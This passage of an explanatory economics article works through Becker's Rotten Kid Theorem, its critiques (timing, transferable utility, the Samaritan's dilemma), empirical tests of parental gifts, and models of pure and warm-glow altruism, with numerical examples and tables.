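Gordon Tullock raised a similar objection in 1977. According to Collins, in *Altruists and the knowledge problem*, Tullock thought that Becker's argument worked only if the damage to the donor exceeded the gift the selfish person would otherwise receive, and that gift exceeded his gain from doing the damage. This is only one of six possible orderings of the three amounts. The condition is too strict if the parent adjusts her gifts gradually, because the gift then only has to shrink by more than the selfish person gains. Suppose Tom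 could take $10 from the parent at a cost to her of $15. The damage is well below his usual gift of $26.67, but he would still end up with $45 instead of $46.67.

### Who has the last word

The theorem depends on who acts first, which Becker did not discuss. Hirshleifer (1977) pointed this out in *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism*, using King Lear as his example. Lear gives his kingdom to two of his daughters and finds out afterwards how they will treat him.

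If the parent in the example gives each child $26.67 first, both have $46.67 when Tom decides whether to sell the scooter. If he sells it, he can consume $56.67, and Sue is left with $31.67. The parent has already given her money away, so she can't reduce Tom's gift in response. A gift made in advance therefore gives Tom no reason to behave, and a parent who foresees the sale has a reason to give less.

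Children usually outlive their parents, which would normally let them act last. A will helps because it lets a parent control the money until her children can no longer misbehave at her expense. According to Collins, Becker called Hirshleifer's comments perceptive but was much less impressed by Tullock's.

### When Tom would rather not work

So far Tom has wanted only money. In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (1989) gave examples in which the theorem fails because children care about other things too. In one, lazy children decide how hard to work before the parent hands out money.

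Suppose Tom can take time off, which would cut his earnings from $20 to $5 and the family's income to $125. The result depends on how the free time affects him and how much the parent knows about it.

The free time might be worth a fixed $10 to Tom. If the parent knows this, she counts it as part of his private utility. When he takes the time off, she equalizes the three utilities at 45, which for Tom is $35 in consumption and $10 worth of free time. Working would give him 46.67, so he works. This is best for the family, since the time off costs $15 and is worth only $10.

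If the parent doesn't notice the free time, she sees a child with only $5 and raises everyone's consumption to $41.67. Tom then has a private utility of 51.67, so he stops working. Tullock also objected that a donor who looks only at income will overcompensate someone who has given up work. Becker replied that he was writing about relatives and close neighbours, whom the donor knows well. Parents know more than charities, but they can still misjudge how much a child enjoys free time.

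Bergstrom's objection holds even when the parent knows how time off affects Tom. Free time may make money more useful, as it does on a holiday. Suppose time off makes every dollar Tom consumes worth 20 percent more to him, so that v_T = 1.2·x_T. With her utility function, the parent still divides consumption equally, at $41.67 each. This gives Tom a private utility of 50, and he takes the time off.

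| What time off does for Tom | His gift if he works | His gift if he takes time off | His utility if he works | His utility if he takes time off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $10, and the parent counts it | $26.67 | $30.00 | 46.67 | 45.00 |
| Worth $10, and the parent doesn't notice | $26.67 | $36.67 | 46.67 | 51.67 |
| Makes each dollar worth 20 percent more, and the parent knows | $26.67 | $36.67 | 46.67 | 50.00 |

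The outcome in the last row is inefficient. If Tom worked and consumed $51, the parent and Sue could have $44.50 each instead of $41.67, and all three would be better off. But Tom doesn't work, because he knows that once he has done the work, the parent will have no reason to give him more than an equal share.

### Conditional transferable utility

Why is a fixed benefit harmless when a benefit that changes the value of money isn't? Hold everyone's actions fixed and let the parent move money around. The best combinations of private utilities she can reach make up the utility possibility frontier for those actions. If Tom works, the frontier is

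v_P + v_T + v_S = 140.

If he takes time off that is worth a fixed $10, the total on the right falls to 135. This frontier is parallel to the first and lies entirely inside it, so the parent has less to share out whichever way she divides it. If time off raises the value of his dollars, the frontier is

v_P + v_T/1.2 + v_S = 125.

The second line has a different slope and crosses the first where Tom's private utility is 90. Below 90, the family does better if he works. Above 90, the family does better if he doesn't, because he has so much money to enjoy in his free time.

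Conditional transferable utility rules out such crossings. It requires the frontiers for different actions to be straight and parallel, so that the parent can always move utility from one person to another at the same rate. Bergstrom showed that private utilities must then have the form

v_i = A(a)·x_i + B_i(a).

Here x_i is what person i spends on consumption. A(a) is the value of a dollar, which may depend on what people do but must be the same for everyone. B_i(a) covers any benefit or harm that doesn't depend on money and can differ between people.

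The theorem follows from adding these utilities up. The total is

F(a) = A(a)·m(a) + the sum of all the B_i(a).

The parent divides F(a) units of utility as she divided dollars before. If everyone's utility is a normal good for her, Tom's share rises with F(a), so he chooses the action that makes F(a) largest, even if another would bring in more income. F is 140 if he goes to work. If his cooking at home instead made everyone's dollar worth 20 percent more, F would rise to 150, and he would stay at home. If it made everyone's dollar worth only 10 percent more, F would fall to 137.5, and he would go to work.

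The condition is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee the result for every parent who treats her children's utilities as normal goods. When two frontiers cross, some parent of this kind prefers her best point on one of them while a child prefers the point she would choose on the other. The result may still hold for a particular family without the condition. If time off made Tom's dollars worth only 5 percent more, the frontiers would still not be parallel, but the parent in the example would leave him with a utility of 43.75, so he would work.

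Bergstrom thought the necessity result also required money to be important enough, meaning roughly that money could compensate people for any change in what the family does. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, argues that this requirement is redundant.

### The price of Tom's utility

Dijkstra explains the failure by the price the parent pays to raise Tom's private utility. When Tom works, one unit costs her a dollar. When he takes time off and enjoys his money more, a unit costs her only about 83 cents, so she buys more of it. Dijkstra proves that a parent who moves last gets the outcome she likes best, whatever the weights in her overall utility, if and only if no child can change the price of his own utility in this way. When she doesn't get her preferred outcome, the result is also inefficient.

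His model is more general than Bergstrom's, in which the parent divides a sum of money. She can instead give time or some other kind of help, and the price can change as she gives more, as long as the children's actions don't change it.

A parent facing a lazy child might do better to move first. If she gives Tom $26.67 and will not add to it, taking time off leaves him with $31.67, which is worth 38 to him. Working gets him 46.67, so he works. In 1975, James Buchanan called the problem such donors face when they move last the Samaritan's dilemma. Dijkstra proves that moving first gives the parent her favourite outcome if and only if a child's action has no net effect at the margin on anyone else, when each person's gain or loss is valued as the parent values it.

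The best time for the parent to give therefore depends on what Tom can do. If he can sell the scooter, which hurts Sue, the parent should wait to give until he has decided. If he can take time off, the parent should give first, because once the gift is fixed, his time off affects only him. If he can do both, neither order works, because he sells the scooter after an early gift and takes time off if he expects a late one.

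An earlier version of *Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra 2002) mentions another solution, which Pollak suggested. The parent makes Tom a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $26.67 if he works and leaves the scooter alone, and nothing otherwise. Tom accepts only if he believes she would really leave him without help. Becker's theorem was attractive because it implied that a loving parent didn't need to make such threats.

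### Weaker conditions

Bergstrom's formula makes an extra dollar worth as much to a rich child as to a poor one. Economists usually assume diminishing returns instead, and Gugl and Leroux (2015), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*, show that the theorem can still hold under that assumption. If each person's private utility is the square root of Bergstrom's expression, the frontiers are curved but still don't cross, because on each of them the squares of the utilities add up to a fixed total F(a). Gugl and Leroux call utilities almost transferable if some transformation of this kind makes the frontiers straight and parallel.

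The parent must then meet a further condition. When raising one person's utility requires giving up more of the others' utility, she must shift towards the others, holding her overall utility fixed. The parent in the example does this, as does any parent who applies an increasing function with diminishing returns to each person's utility and adds up the results. Gugl and Leroux prove that, for parents who meet both conditions, the theorem holds if and only if utilities are almost transferable. Children may then be able to change how much of the others' utility must be given up to raise their own, but they don't gain by doing so at the family's expense. The result would also apply to a federal government that helps regions after they have chosen their policies, and that thinks a dollar does more good in a poor region than in a rich one.

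It doesn't rescue the case of Tom's time off, because those frontiers cross, but a stricter parent who insisted on equal private utilities would. Benjamin (2010) shows in *Social Preferences and the Efficiency of Bilateral Exchange* that when two people act one after the other, the outcome can be efficient without conditional transferable utility if the second follows a fairness rule, such as always splitting the benefits equally. With the stricter parent, Tom's time off would leave all three of them with about 44, compared with 46.67 if he worked. He would then work, because he could raise his own utility only by raising everyone's. The earlier parent gave him more than the others because his utility took less to raise.

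### Moving house and heating it

Bergstrom credits Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak with showing that the theorem can also fail dramatically when a family makes a large, all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to move or whether to have a child.

Such choices can easily make a child rich enough that the parent stops giving to him. Say Tom could take a job in another city that would raise his income from $20 to $60 but cost his parent and sister $50 between them, because they would have to pay for help he now gives them. The family would be $10 poorer, with $130 to divide. The parent would like everyone to consume about $43, but she can't take money from Tom, so he moves and keeps his $60. He would have turned down a smaller opportunity that brought him $4 and cost the others $5, because he would still have relied on a gift. Lindbeck and Weibull, and Bruce and Waldman, showed that the theorem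 also fails when children can choose between spending now and saving for later.

Richard Cornes and Emilson Silva seemed to have found a large class of cases in which the theorem holds without conditional transferable utility. In their 1999 model, the children pay for something that the whole family shares, such as heating, and the parent then divides the remaining money between them. Chiappori and Werning (2002), in *Comment on “Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection”*, restate the argument for two children. The parent's division depends on the total spent on heating, not on who paid for it. Suppose another dollar of heating would reduce Tom's consumption by 40 cents and Sue's by 60 cents. If both are choosing how much to pay, Tom stops when the last dollar of heating is worth 40 cents to him, and Sue stops when it is worth 60 cents to her. Together they value it at one dollar, which is what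 it costs, so the amount of heating is efficient.

Chiappori and Werning agree with this reasoning but show that it almost never applies. Both children have to be satisfied with the same total, and there is usually no such total. One of their examples has private utilities of a form that includes

v_T = ln x_T + ln Q and v_S = ln x_S + 0.5·ln Q,

where Q is the amount spent on heating. Sue cares about warmth half as much as Tom does. If they have $120 between them and the parent divides the remainder equally, Tom wants $60 of heating and Sue wants $40. Tom pays the whole $60, and Sue pays nothing. They then value the last dollar of heating at only 75 cents between them, so the house is too warm. A parent who gave their utilities equal weight would have spent about $51.

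The result does hold if the children have identical tastes and the parent treats them alike. It also holds in some unequal cases, but almost any small change in tastes or in the parent's weights makes it fail. Dijkstra notes that even when the total is right, the model doesn't determine how much each child contributes.

### How parents' gifts respond to income

According to the theorem, parents adjust their gifts so fully that only the family's total income matters, and children foresee this and act on it. Economists have mostly tested these two claims separately.

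Under the first claim, if a dollar moves from Tom to his parent, her gift to him should rise by exactly one dollar. He now has $19 and she has $101, but the total is still $140, so he should still consume $46.67, which requires a gift of $27.67. This doesn't depend on how much she cares about him, as long as she gives him money both before and after the change. Bourlès and colleagues found the same pooling of incomes in networks, and economists have used it to argue that government debt doesn't affect what families consume.

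Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1995; journal version 1997) tested the prediction in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. Among parents who were giving money to a grown child, the gift rose by less than 13 cents when a dollar of income moved from the child to the parents. Roughly 8 cents came from the child's lower income and 5 cents from the parents' higher income.

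Even altruistic parents might not adjust this year's gift to this year's income, because if they expect to help a child for years, they may not mind when they do it. Altonji and colleagues therefore based the test on a model in which future income is uncertain and people can't always borrow, both of which give parents a reason to help when the child is short of money. They also allowed some families to be more altruistic than others. A poor choice of formula for the parents' concern can't explain the gap between 13 cents and a dollar, because all such formulas give the same prediction.

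With responses this small, the theorem's incentive almost disappears. If Tom took $10 in a way that cost his parent $15, she would reduce her gift to him by about 80 cents because he was richer and 75 cents because she was poorer, so he would keep about $8.45 of the $10. These estimates come from ordinary differences in income, and a parent may react more strongly to a theft than to a bad year at work. But that stronger reaction would be punishment, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

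Parents might also make up the difference in their wills. In *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, Altonji and Villanueva estimated that parents pass on about 2 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources in gifts during their lives and 2 to 3 cents in bequests, with higher figures for richer parents. The parent in the example passes on 67 cents. This comparison is a weaker test of altruism, because the average presumably includes many parents who give nothing, and the theory doesn't predict that they would respond. But it suggests that few families have a parent who is always ready to give more, as the theorem requires.

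Some gifts may be payments. Donald Cox distinguished altruism from exchange, in which a parent must pay the child enough to get him to do what she wants. A child with a good salary may need a larger offer before he gives up a weekend to help her, so gifts could rise with his income. Cox reported in 1987 that people with higher incomes received larger gifts. The 8-cent response in the later study has the opposite sign, as altruism predicts, but it is small enough to be consistent with a mix of the two motives.

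### Children in the laboratory

In *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004) tested the claim about children in a laboratory. Parents and children each received some money and divided it between a private account and a group account. In games of this type, putting money in the group account earns more for the group but less for the contributor. If a dollar in the group account paid 50 cents to each of four people, for example, the contributor would lose 50 cents and the group would gain a dollar overall. A selfish child who expected a parent to even out the family's earnings afterwards should put everything into the group account.

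Parents and children both contributed more when playing with their own family than with strangers, but the children contributed less than would have maximised the family's income. *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, citing a 1997 report of this research, adds that children gave less than parents and that their contributions generally fell as the game went on. If children were gradually learning what was good for them, Becker's theory would have predicted that their contributions would rise.

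The larger contributions to family members are weak evidence for the theorem, since children who were fond of their families would have done the same. The shortfall is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The children may have failed to think ahead to what their parents would do, or they may have correctly expected their parents to let them keep what they won. The survey evidence makes the second explanation plausible, because a child whose parents offset only 13 cents in the dollar has good reason to keep some money in the private account.

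## When more altruism makes people worse off

In the surveys, parents adjusted their gifts too little to give a selfish child much reason to behave. But if a parent adjusts her gifts fully, her child can get more help by making himself poor.

### Spending now and needing help later

Suppose Tom has $120 this year and will have no income next year, when his mother will have $60. His private utility is the logarithm of what he spends this year plus the logarithm of what he spends next year. Hers is the logarithm of what she spends next year. She cares about his private utility as much as her own, so next year she will split whatever they have equally between them.

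Each dollar Tom saves therefore gives him only 50 cents more to spend next year. He spends $90 now and saves $30, his parent gives him $15, and each of them has $45 next year. Both would be better off if he saved $55 and she gave him $10, since he could spend $65 in each year and she would keep $50. But once he had saved $55, she would want to give him only $2.50, so he can't count on the $10.

If Tom believed the parent would refuse to help, he would save $60 and each of them would have $60 next year, which is the outcome she likes best. But her concern for him makes a refusal hard to believe. If her weight on his private utility were just under 0.8, he would save $60 and get no gift. If it were just above 0.8, he would save only $30 and rely on her. He would gain almost nothing from the change, and her consumption would fall from $60 to about $50.

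In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975), Buchanan described two versions of this predicament. As Dijkstra explains them, the passive Samaritan's payoff depends only on how much he gives, while the active Samaritan's also depends on whether the recipient works. Buchanan made no assumption about why the Samaritan helps. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to his model and finds that altruism alone can't explain the dilemma. The Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing in return. More altruistic Samaritans are less likely to have what Buchanan called strategic courage, the willingness to refuse help now to encourage better behaviour later.

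Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, found the same problem when they extended Becker's one-period model to two periods. Tom's parent acts last, as Becker's theorem requires, but Tom can spend some of the money before she divides the rest. She knows he has already spent $90, but that doesn't make another dollar any less useful to him now, so she doesn't give him less of what remains.

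Lindbeck and Weibull studied the dilemma in 1988, and *A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers* highlights their finding that a two-period model can have several equilibria. Suppose Tom has $125 this year, his parent has $100, neither will earn anything next year, and they decide at the same time how much to save. In one equilibrium, nobody expects a gift, so Tom spends $62.50 each year and his parent spends $50. In the other, both expect a gift, so Tom spends $90 now and saves $35, while his parent saves $55 and gives him $10 next year. Each responds sensibly to the other in both equilibria, but the parent is worse off in the second.

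One remedy is to give early. Suppose the parent in the first example gives Tom $10 this year. With $130, he would do better to spend $65 each year than to spend $90 now and have $45 next year after her help. She would keep $50, so the smaller, earlier gift leaves both of them better off. The drawback, as with the scooter, is that she then has less influence over what he does.

A gift in kind limits Tom's choices instead of his parent's. She could pay for a course or a pension that he can't turn into spending money this year. As with the box of vegetables, this works only if the gift is larger than the amount he would have set aside for the purpose himself.

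Organisations can also adopt rules that make refusal easier. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* argues that private rules can ease the dilemma, using evidence from an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s.

The problem arises because Tom spends before his parent decides what to give, and she cares about him too much to refuse. Missing information isn't the cause, since she knows exactly what he has spent. The same concern is valuable when Tom is poor through bad luck. If a fire destroyed his savings, this parent would give him half of her $60, while a selfish parent would leave him with nothing.

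### Threats that a kind person won't carry out

Concern for others can also make an agreement harder to enforce. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, point out that altruists may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals.

Suppose Ann and Ben can keep their jobs, which give each of them a private utility of 7, or start a business together. If Ben is honest, the business gives each of them 10. If he cheats, he gets 14 and Ann gets 4, unless she closes the business, which leaves her with 5 and him with 6.

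If Ben cheats, a selfish Ann would close the business, since she gets 5 from closing it and 4 from keeping it open. Ben knows this, so he is honest and both get 10. Now suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.25 on Ben's private utility. After he cheats, closing the business is worth 6.5 to her and keeping it open is worth 7.5, so she keeps it open. Ben would therefore cheat, and Ann foresees this. She keeps her job instead, which is worth 8.75 to her, and both of them get 7 instead of 10.

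The table shows what happens when both care about each other's private utility to the same degree.

| Weight on the other's private utility | What happens | Ann's private utility | Ben's private utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/8 | Ben is honest because Ann would punish him | 10 | 10 |
| Between 1/8 and 3/7 | They don't start the business | 7 | 7 |
| Between 3/7 and 2/3 | Ben cheats and Ann puts up with it | 4 | 14 |
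| Above 2/3 | Ben is honest because he cares about Ann | 10 | 10 |

Ann's concern for Ben causes the problem because it changes what she wants to do after he cheats. A contract that automatically closed the business if he cheated would solve it. Missing information would also help, because Ben would be honest if he wrongly believed that Ann was selfish.

Ann's decision to keep her job fits another point in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, that altruists may take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation. For example, a parent might spend money she would rather have saved, so that she has less to give away.

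*The Limits to Altruism* uses a model of sequential punishment to make a stronger claim, that too much altruism is harmful for reasons that apply generally. The example only partly supports this. Moderate concern is harmful, but strong concern on both sides prevents the harm because Ben no longer needs a threat to stop him from cheating. If only Ann's concern is strong, she starts the business and Ben cheats her.

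*Who cooperates in repeated games* (2013) measured altruism by how much people gave away in a simple division task, and compared this with their play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. More generous people cooperated more than others only when self-interested players could not have sustained cooperation. This suggests that altruism helps most where threats don't work. It doesn't show that altruists are worse at cooperating where threats do work, but Bernheim and Stark were writing about families, whose members may find it harder to punish each other than strangers do.

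### When each wants the other to have it

In Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, Romeo and Juliet love each other and both love spaghetti. Suppose one helping remains, worth 4 in private utility to whoever eats it, and each puts a weight of 3 on the other's private utility. Each then gets 12 from watching the other eat but only 4 from eating. If both reach for the food, they split it and each gets 8. If both hold back, the food goes cold and neither eats it.

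When they decide at the same time and cannot coordinate, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to reach for the food half the time. They waste it one time in four, and their overall utility averages 6, compared with 8 if they always split it. With weights below 1, both would always reach for it.

Two people who respect each other's overall preferences can't have this problem, as long as their concern is weak enough for the equations to make sense. Let a be Romeo's weight on Juliet's overall utility, and b her weight on his. Romeo wants Juliet to eat only if a times her gain is larger than his, and Juliet wants Romeo to eat only if b times his gain is larger than hers. Both can be true only if ab is greater than 1, which the limit on their concern rules out. The lovers in the example can have the problem because they care about how much the other enjoys the meal but ignore the other's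 wish to give it away.

Romeo and Juliet each hold back out of concern for the other, and food goes to waste because neither knows what the other will do. If Juliet pushed the plate away first, Romeo would eat.

Game theorists call it a Berge equilibrium when people act entirely for one another. No player would be better off if the others changed their actions, even if they all changed together. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leads both players to cooperate, because cooperating helps the other player.

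Acting for each other's benefit works less well when people disagree about what to do together. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, uses a game in which two people want to attend the same concert. Going to Bach together gives Ann a payoff of 2 and Ben 1, going to Stravinsky together gives Ann 1 and Ben 2, and going separately gives both 0. Going to either concert together is a Berge equilibrium, because each person's choice is the best one for the other, given where the other is going. But if Ann goes to Stravinsky for Ben's sake and he goes to Bach for hers, both get 0. Istrate also notes that some three-player games have no Berge equilibrium, even if the players can choose their actions at random.

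### Designing rules for strategic altruists

In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) ask whether a planner could design good institutions for people who play Berge equilibria. The planner has a rule that specifies which outcomes are acceptable given people's preferences. She doesn't know those preferences, although the people know one another's, so she sets up a procedure in which everyone sends a message and the messages together determine the outcome.

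The procedure has to match the rule exactly. Whatever people's preferences are, each acceptable outcome must result from some Berge equilibrium, and every Berge equilibrium must lead to an acceptable outcome.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are choosing a holiday together, with these preferences:

| | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Sea | Sea | Mountains |
| Second choice | City | Mountains | City |
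| Third choice | Mountains | City | Sea |

Under the king-maker rule, Ann names either Ben or Cat, and that person picks the holiday. The acceptable outcomes are therefore the sea and the mountains. Self-interested players reach exactly these outcomes if they follow that procedure. For strategic altruists, no procedure works:

1. One equilibrium must lead to the mountains, which Ann likes least. Ben and Cat must be unable to get her anything better while her message stays the same. Her message must therefore lead to the mountains whatever they do.
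2. Another equilibrium must lead to the sea, which Cat likes least. By the same reasoning, Cat's message in that equilibrium must lead to the sea whatever the others do.
3. Ann could send her message from the first equilibrium while Cat sends hers from the second. They would then have to go to both places.

This argument relies on a lemma called the cross-profile bound. Take one equilibrium for each person, possibly from situations where people have different preferences, and let each person send their message from that equilibrium. No one can be better off under the resulting outcome than in their own equilibrium, because otherwise the others could have made that person better off there by changing their messages. Every such combination of messages therefore needs an outcome that is low enough in everyone's ranking, and there may not be one.

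Savva and colleagues use the lemma to prove two impossibility results. The first is that no procedure works in general for the weak Pareto rule, which accepts an outcome unless everybody prefers another. The holiday example is enough to show this, because the rule accepts both the sea and the mountains.

The second result shows that the planner gains little by settling for a rule that accepts only some of the efficient outcomes. If people may rank the outcomes in any order, without ties, the only efficient rules that can work always choose the favourite outcome of one fixed person. The proof is by contradiction. If there were no such dictator, everyone would sometimes be denied their first choice. The lemma implies that no single outcome could be better for all of them than what they got on those occasions. But there is a cycle of preferences in which one outcome would be better for all of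 them.

With self-interested players, a similar result holds for two people but not for three or more. Savva and colleagues prove that any rule that works for strategic altruists also works for self-interested people, but some rules that work for self-interested people fail for strategic altruists. They call this difference an altruism tax. When two self-interested people send matching messages and a third sends a different one, the planner can treat the third as the deviator. With strategic altruists, the other two may have changed their messages together to help the third, so the planner can't tell who deviated.

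These results concern an unusual kind of altruism, so they don't show that caring for others generally makes people hard to govern. Strategic altruists have no concern weights. They ignore their own interests completely when they act, and the definition considers everything a person's opponents could jointly do for her. Savva and colleagues report that studies of more ordinary altruism have mostly found that it helps. Kucuksenel (2012), for instance, found that more altruism tends to bring the supply of public goods closer to the efficient level. The test in those studies was also easier, because a good outcome only had to be one of the possible equilibria.

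The paradox depends on the planner not knowing what people want, since otherwise she could simply choose an acceptable outcome. The results also depend on allowing every possible ranking. Suppose, for example, that people are pairing off and everyone thinks staying single is the worst outcome. A procedure can then produce exactly the stable pairings, those in which no two people would rather leave their partners for each other. It works because leaving everyone single is always bad enough to satisfy the lemma.

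### Caring about the wrong people

Concern for only some of the people affected can also do harm. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) gives an example in which such concern closes a market. We can think of the four traders as two bakers with four loaves each and two cheesemakers with four cheeses each. Each trader decides how much to bring to market. The bakers then share the cheese in proportion to the bread they brought, and the cheesemakers share the bread in the same way.

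A loaf is worth 2/3 to either baker. A cheese is worth 1 to the first baker and 2 to the second, and the first baker puts a weight of 0.5 on the second's private utility. If he brings more bread, he gets more cheese, but all of it comes out of the second baker's share. Each cheese he gains adds 1 to his private utility and takes 2 from hers, which lowers his overall utility by 1 through his concern for her. The two effects cancel, leaving him with only the loss of his bread, so he brings none.

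The second baker is now the only one selling bread. She gets all the cheese on offer however little bread she brings, so she always wants to bring a little less. In the only equilibrium, nobody trades, although all four would be better off if each baker swapped one loaf for 0.8 of a cheese.

Here the altruism itself makes people worse off, because it extends to a competitor but not to the customers. Lombardi and Tonin prove that if traders care only about people on the other side of the market, and the private gains from trade are large enough, an equilibrium with trade always exists. They also cite earlier work showing that concern for others has no effect in fully competitive markets, where no single trader can change the price.

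On a road, the harm can come from drivers who don't care about the others. Suppose crossing a bridge takes each driver 10 minutes for every car using it, so if three cars use it, each takes 30 minutes. Two drivers have to use the bridge. Ann can take the bridge or a 42-minute detour, and Ben can take the bridge or a 35-minute tunnel. Ann and Ben choose at the same time. A driver who cares about the others counts each minute another driver loses as 0.75 of a minute of their own.

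| Who cares about the others | Ann | Ben | Each of the other two | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 35 | 30 | 125 |
| Only Ann | 42 | 30 | 30 | 132 |
| Ann and Ben | 42 | 35 | 20 | 117 |

When only Ann cares, she takes the detour to save the others time, and Ben takes her place on the bridge. The two drivers she wanted to help gain nothing, and the total delay rises. If Ann could commit to a route first and let Ben see it, she would stay on the bridge, knowing that he would take her place if she left. When Ben also cares, he stays in the tunnel, and Ann's detour saves the other two drivers 10 minutes each.

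## Giving for its own sake: warm glow and pure altruism

In most of the examples so far, one or two people have cared a good deal about whoever needed help. A stranger in poverty may have millions of people who each care about him slightly. His welfare is then a public good for them, because a gift from any one of them pleases all the others, even those who gave nothing. Each therefore has a reason to leave the giving to someone else. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want on moral grounds but nobody wants enough to pay for alone, and credits Milton Friedman with first identifying the problem.

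### Refusing to donate and voting for a tax

In *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, Kaarel Hänni imagines that Ann lives in a country of 10 million rich people, while 10 million poor people live abroad. Each rich person is 100 times as wealthy as each poor one, and everyone's private utility is the logarithm of their wealth. A gift of $100 therefore adds about 100 times as much to a poor person's private utility as it takes from a rich person's. Ann gives everyone else's private utility the same small weight, w.

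Let one unit be the private utility that a rich person loses by paying $100. If Ann donates $100 by herself, her overall utility changes by

100w − 1,

so she donates only if w is more than 1/100. Now suppose a law takes $100 from every rich citizen and sends it to a poor person. Her overall utility changes by

10⁷·100w − (10⁷ − 1)·w − 1.

The first term is the gain to the poor, the second is the loss to the other taxpayers, and the last is her own loss. The total is positive if w is more than about one in a billion.

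At a weight of 0.001, Ann would lose one unit by donating and gain only 0.1, so she keeps her money. The law would bring her a net gain of about 990,000 units. She can vote for it and never donate without being a hypocrite, because her $100 pays for one gift if she donates but comes with ten million gifts under the law. Hänni adds that taxes cause some waste, which favours private charity. At this weight, though, Ann would support the law even if waste used up 98 percent of the money.

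Ann needs only ten partners with the same weight as hers. If all eleven agreed to give $100 each, they would all be better off. But each would gain only 0.09 units by taking part, and 0.99 by letting the other ten pay. Forethought's researchers were at first optimistic that voluntary contracts could solve this problem, but came to think that free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. Governments mostly deal with it by making everyone pay.

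### A tax that leaves the charity no richer

The law works in Hänni's example because nobody was giving beforehand. A tax has a different effect on people who already give. Suppose Ann is a pure altruist, which here means that her overall utility depends only on her own consumption, x, and on the total, G, that a charity receives. Her income is y, other people give H, and she gives g. Then

x + g = y and G = g + H, so x + G = y + H.

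Ann is in effect dividing y + H between herself and the charity, and the total she wants the charity to have depends only on that sum. If the government taxes her $10 and passes it to the charity, y falls by $10 and H rises by $10. The sum is unchanged, so she wants the charity to have the same total as before and gives $10 less, which is called complete crowd-out.

For example, let U_A = ln x + ln G, where x is what Ann keeps and G is the charity's total funding. Suppose Ann has $100 and others give $60. She divides the $160 equally, so she keeps $80 and gives $20. If a tax then moves $10 from Ann to the charity, she has $90 and the charity has $70 before her gift. She now gives $10, and the charity still ends up with $80.

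The argument holds only if Ann's original gift is at least as large as the tax. If the tax were $30, the charity would have $90 before she gave anything. That is more than she wants it to have, so she would give nothing, and the charity's total would rise by $10.

The same reasoning covers transfers between givers. If a dollar moves from Ann to another donor, she gives a dollar less and the other donor gives a dollar more, so the total stays the same. This is much like the pooling of incomes in the networks that Bourlès and colleagues studied. Peter Warr stated the result in the title of his 1983 paper, *The Private Provision of a Public Good is Independent of the Distribution of Income*. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) add that larger redistributions change who gives, and so can change the total.

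### Too few givers

Pure altruism also has an odd implication for large groups. With the utility function above, everyone who gives consumes as much as the charity receives in total, and anyone whose income is below that total gives nothing. Suppose everyone has these preferences and incomes are evenly spread up to $100,000.

| People in the group | Number who give | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | about $87,000 |
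| 10,000 | 140 | about $98,600 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,400 | about $99,900 |

Total giving can never exceed the income of the richest person, however many people there are. A million people who care as much about the charity as about their own consumption would give it less than ten cents each on average. Andreoni (1988) proved more generally, in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, that the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows.

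Giving is far more widespread in practice than in this example. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni, 2007) reports that charities in the United States received over $260 billion in 2005, and that almost 70 percent of households said they gave. Some of that money went to small groups, since religious organisations receive the largest share of donations. But even in a congregation of 200 people, the example would have only 19 givers. Bernheim (1986) concluded that the pure model had "untenable implications" and that economists should reexamine why people contribute.

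### Adding the glow

Andreoni's answer was to let people care about their own gift as well as the total. In a version with logarithms, Ann's overall utility is

U_A = (1 − α − β)·ln x + α·ln G + β·ln g,

where α measures her concern for the charity's total and β measures her warm glow. At β = 0 she is a pure altruist, and at α = 0 she cares only about her own consumption and the act of giving. Andreoni calls someone with both motives an impure altruist.

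The table compares three versions of Ann. Each has $100 and gives $20 when others give $60, so an observer could not tell them apart. The government then taxes each of them $10 and gives the money to the charity.

| What Ann cares about besides her own consumption | α | β | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Rise in the charity's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 0.5 | 0 | $20 | $10 | none |
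| Both | 0.4 | 0.04 | $20 | $14.72 | $4.72 |
| Her own gift | 0 | 0.2 | $20 | $18 | $8 |

To see where the middle row comes from, note that Ann stops giving when a dollar is worth as much to her kept as given:

(1 − α − β)/x = α/G + β/g.

Before the tax, both sides are 0.007. Suppose that after the tax she cut her gift by the full $10, as a pure altruist would. Her consumption and the charity's total would be back at $80, so the left side would still be 0.007. But because her own gift would be only $10, the right side would rise to 0.009. Another dollar given would then be worth more to her than a dollar kept, so she cuts her gift by only $5.28, which is a crowd-out of 53 percent.

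The total an impure altruist wants generally depends on both y + H and H itself. The tax raises H but leaves y + H unchanged. If each extra dollar in H then raises the total she wants by q dollars, her own gift falls by 1 − q dollars.

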